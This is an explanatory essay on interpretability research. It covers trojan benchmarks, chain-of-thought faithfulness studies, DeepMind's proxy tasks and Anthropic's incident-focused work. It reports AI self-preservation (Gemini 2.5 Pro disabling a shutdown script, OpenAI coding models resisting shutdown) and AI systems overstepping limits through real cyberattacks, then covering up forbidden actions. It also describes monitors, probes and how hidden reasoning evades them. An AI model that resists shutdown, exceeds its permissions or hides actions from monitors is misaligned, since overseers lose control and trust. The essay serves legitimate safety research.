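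Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought there was a significant chance it would not work. It was also unclear how to define the "deliberate" failures that the guarantee should rule out. Enumerative safety gave Anthropic a good reason to work on superposition, but it can show that a model is safe only if all three premises hold, and by 2026 researchers had not established any of them for a large language model.

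### The engineer's objection

Other critics doubted that interpretability was useful even for modest purposes. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts in which he asked whether an engineer with a real problem would choose an interpretability tool over the alternatives. He found few examples of this. He argued that researchers often worked on very small models, showed their best cases and judged explanations by whether they looked right, and that much mechanistic work relied on a person guessing the mechanism, which would get harder as models grew.

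Casper's remedy was to test tools on problems with known answers, such as finding *trojans*. A trojan is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network, for example by training an image classifier to label any picture that contains a certain patch as "goldfish". The network behaves normally on ordinary test images, so finding a trojan resembles finding deception that appears only in rare circumstances.

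Casper and colleagues put 12 trojans into an image classifier and tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for an answer. Many of the methods failed even when the researchers gave them images containing the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The team also tested nine methods that don't require the trigger because they generate images from the network itself.

The benchmark is good evidence that popular explanation methods were unreliable. It is weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability, because the 16 methods belonged to the saliency-map tradition that Olah had wanted to get away from. A planted trojan links one trigger to one answer, so it may also be easier to find than deception that develops in training.

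Casper challenged mechanistic researchers to work out the hidden rules that two small networks had learned. One network classified handwritten digits and the other classified pairs of numbers. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both in May 2023. Their success showed that mechanistic methods could find an unknown rule, though only in networks far smaller than a commercial language model.

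One reply to Casper was that a young field needs time before it can compete. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from late 2023, calls this the "industrial policy" argument, after governments that subsidise a promising industry before it is competitive. The argument is reasonable, but it would equally justify work on a method that will never be competitive, so anyone who accepts it needs a way to decide when to stop.

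Olah objected to the engineering standard more directly. He expected researchers in a field without an agreed theory to learn more by following their own tastes than by working backwards from safety goals. Later results mostly supported Casper on the need for baselines. For example, ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Casper's preferred kind of test also spread, and the 2025 and 2026 audits of models with hidden behaviours follow the same principle as the trojan benchmark.

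### Against almost every theory of impact

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). Segerie reviewed the uses on Nanda's list and argued that interpretability was poorly suited to nearly all of them. To Segerie, detecting deception this way seemed out of reach, and methods that ignored the model's internals would probably work better for most other purposes. Interpretability might even do harm, by helping developers build more capable models or by giving them false confidence. Segerie also thought too many new safety researchers were choosing the field.

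Nanda has since come to agree with some of this. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the field was probably too popular relative to other safety research and that its most ambitious vision was probably dead. Nanda now saw the field as having a good chance of achieving something moderately important, rather than a small chance of achieving something enormously important. Nanda also warned against expecting any single method to guarantee safety, and recommended combining several imperfect ones.

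Segerie's comparison leaves out the use of interpretability alongside other methods. Suppose one monitor reads a model's output and misses 20% of harmful actions, while another reads its activations and misses 30%. If the two miss cases independently, together they miss only 6%. But if the activation monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, together they still miss 20%, and the activation monitor adds nothing. The weaker method's value therefore depends on whether it catches cases the other misses, which a comparison of average accuracy doesn't show.

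In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. This is the best counterexample to the claim that some other method will work better. The DeepMind team said it couldn't think of an alternative it expected to work better.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Since 2022, developers have improved models' answers by having the models write out their reasoning first, a technique called *chain of thought*. If this text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer, then for many purposes an auditor can read it instead of using interpretability methods, which take much more work. Two studies in 2023 tested whether the text is faithful.

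*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions with a hidden bias. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the biased answers, but only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias.

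Lanham and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic instead altered the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used four tests:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the rest.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. A model that relied on its reasoning should often change its answer.
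- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from having more tokens to compute with.
- They paraphrased the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the models were probably not hiding information in their exact choice of words.

Cutting the reasoning short changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, possibly because a more capable model can answer more of the questions without working them out in text.

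Later models trained to reason at length still have this problem. Nanda described a study in which models sometimes agreed both that magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium and that aluminium has a higher one than magnesium. Each time, the model selected facts in its written reasoning to support its answer.

Nanda thinks that faithfulness is too high a standard, and that it is more useful to ask whether the reasoning is *monitorable*, meaning that the model could not do something dangerous without some sign of it in the text. A preference for option (A) takes no planning, so it can affect an answer without being written down. But sabotaging a large program without detection takes many steps, which are hard to leave out for a model that needs the text as working memory. The studies of 2023 therefore show that a written explanation can be false, but they are weak evidence about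 whether a monitor would miss a complicated plot.

An experiment at DeepMind showed how useful a model's written reasoning can be. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned in the prompt that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team first tried the simplest method, reading the model's reasoning, and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions mattered more. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

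The change to the prompt makes this convincing, since the written explanation alone might have been false. The result may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Much of the field had lowered its expectations before the DeepMind team announced its change of direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layperson's guide from 2026, describes how the excitement of 2023 faded as methods that had worked on tiny models gave vaguer and less consistent results on real ones.

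*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and chooses a *proxy task*, which can be measured on current models and should indicate progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to catch models that hide their aims, a proxy task might be to find a secret that researchers have trained into a model. The team tries prompting, probes and steering before more complicated methods. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they set a time limit, often two weeks, and then look for a task on which the findings help.

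The team's view of networks helps to explain the change. The team suspects that the main influences on a model's behaviour have an understandable structure, but that a long tail of messy rules also contributes to performance. Interpretability research had made progress on the main structure but very little on the long tail. A partial account might therefore be good enough for many practical purposes while a complete one remained out of reach.

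A companion post from Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to the uses of interpretability. It abandons the goal of proving a model safe in favor of investigating particular incidents. For instance, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the developer needs to know whether it was confused or *scheming* (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate). Showing that the model schemed once requires evidence about only that event. To show that it never schemes, the developer would need evidence about every input, which brings back all the problems of enumerative safety.

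The companion post also recommends probes as a first layer of monitoring, because they reuse numbers the model has already computed and so need very little extra computation. A slower monitor that uses more computation could then examine only the cases the probe flagged. Another suggestion is to suppress an unwanted concept inside the model during training, so that the model learns a different solution. Both the post and the team accept that enough training pressure will break such methods, and that better training data is often a simpler answer.

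The team also considered how to study models that reason in text, since most mechanistic methods were built for the computation of a single token. One approach it has supervised measures how much each sentence $s$ matters:

$$I(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text through } s) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{text before } s)$$

The researchers estimate both probabilities by letting the model continue from each point about 100 times. If 40 of 100 continuations starting before the sentence reach the right answer, and 85 of 100 starting after it do, the sentence has an importance of 0.45. This method finds the turning points in a long chain of reasoning without using activations. A researcher could then examine the activations at those points.

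As the team says, such work no longer fits most definitions of mechanistic interpretability. The team's work now includes anything that uses a model's internals or tries to understand the model. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its internals, mainly for control. The shutdown experiment also qualifies because it helped explain a model's behavior, although it didn't use internals.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

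Anthropic kept its long-term goal for longer. In December 2025 the DeepMind team described a small group at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that already did practical work but in a different way, exploring a question freely and using measurable tasks mostly to check its conclusions at the end. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's whole interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks fully. The team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models' thinking at higher levels of abstraction.

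Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the pattern that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023. It also weakens Nanda's argument for monitorability, which depends on models needing to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks.

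Future designs could make the problem worse. Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of words. Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably adopt such models eventually, because a vector holds more information than a token. Auditors would then have no written reasoning to read and would need something like a translation of the vectors.

Anthropic's other main reason is that it has real incidents to explain. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time and which parts of the situation influenced it. Tools that translate activations into text have been easier to develop than a full account of the mechanisms. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable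 enough to be the main defence.

Investigating single incidents can produce false findings. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some appeared to respond by chance.

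An investigator with a large dictionary of features could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they compare 34 million features between runs in which a model misbehaved and runs in which it didn't, and accept any difference that would occur by chance no more than one time in a thousand. Even if none of the features were related to the misbehaviour, about 34,000 would pass, and some would probably have suggestive labels such as "secrecy" or "guilt". Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. If a model appears to have schemed, the obvious alternative is that it was confused, and changing the instructions, as DeepMind did, can help to distinguish the two.

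### The case against the change

Some alignment researchers fear that the field is giving up on the kind of work that produces major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, and probably wouldn't have found them by choosing only projects likely to produce useful results within ten years. On this view, if every project must have practical results, researchers will make small improvements to safety but never learn how intelligence works. People who expect small improvements to be insufficient have the most reason to object to this requirement.

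The DeepMind team accepts part of this argument but disagrees about how much basic research the field should do. They think some researchers should continue it, but that curiosity already attracts more people to it than its results justify, so the next researcher to join would usually do more good on a practical problem. They also think very capable AI may arrive soon, in which case a theory that takes twenty years would come too late. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much time is left, which interpretability results cannot settle.

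A different objection is that practical interpretability combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Working with activations is slow and expensive, yet the results have to compete with prompting and other methods that don't require it. Researchers will tend to judge projects by whether they improve a score, dropping some that reveal something true about a model and keeping others that work for reasons nobody understands. Over time the field could lose its ability to explain models while becoming only slightly better at controlling them.

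The team responds that a proxy task can measure understanding. A researcher who claims to know how a model does something can predict the effect of an untried intervention, and that prediction could be wrong. This works well for individual claims and is close to the standard that circuit researchers had already set themselves, but it gives less protection to a long project that yields no testable predictions in its first year.

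Researchers can also solve a proxy task without making progress on the goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a badly designed test but miss a careful liar. In an early exercise, teams had to discover a model's hidden goal. They had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some of the winning methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. The DeepMind team still considers the exercise valuable, but doubts that such a search would work on a model whose goal had developed without anyone writing it down.

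This problem is hard to avoid because researchers need tasks with known answers to measure progress, but they worry most about cases where nobody knows the answer. Planting a secret in a model gives them an answer to check against, but they choose what form the secret takes.
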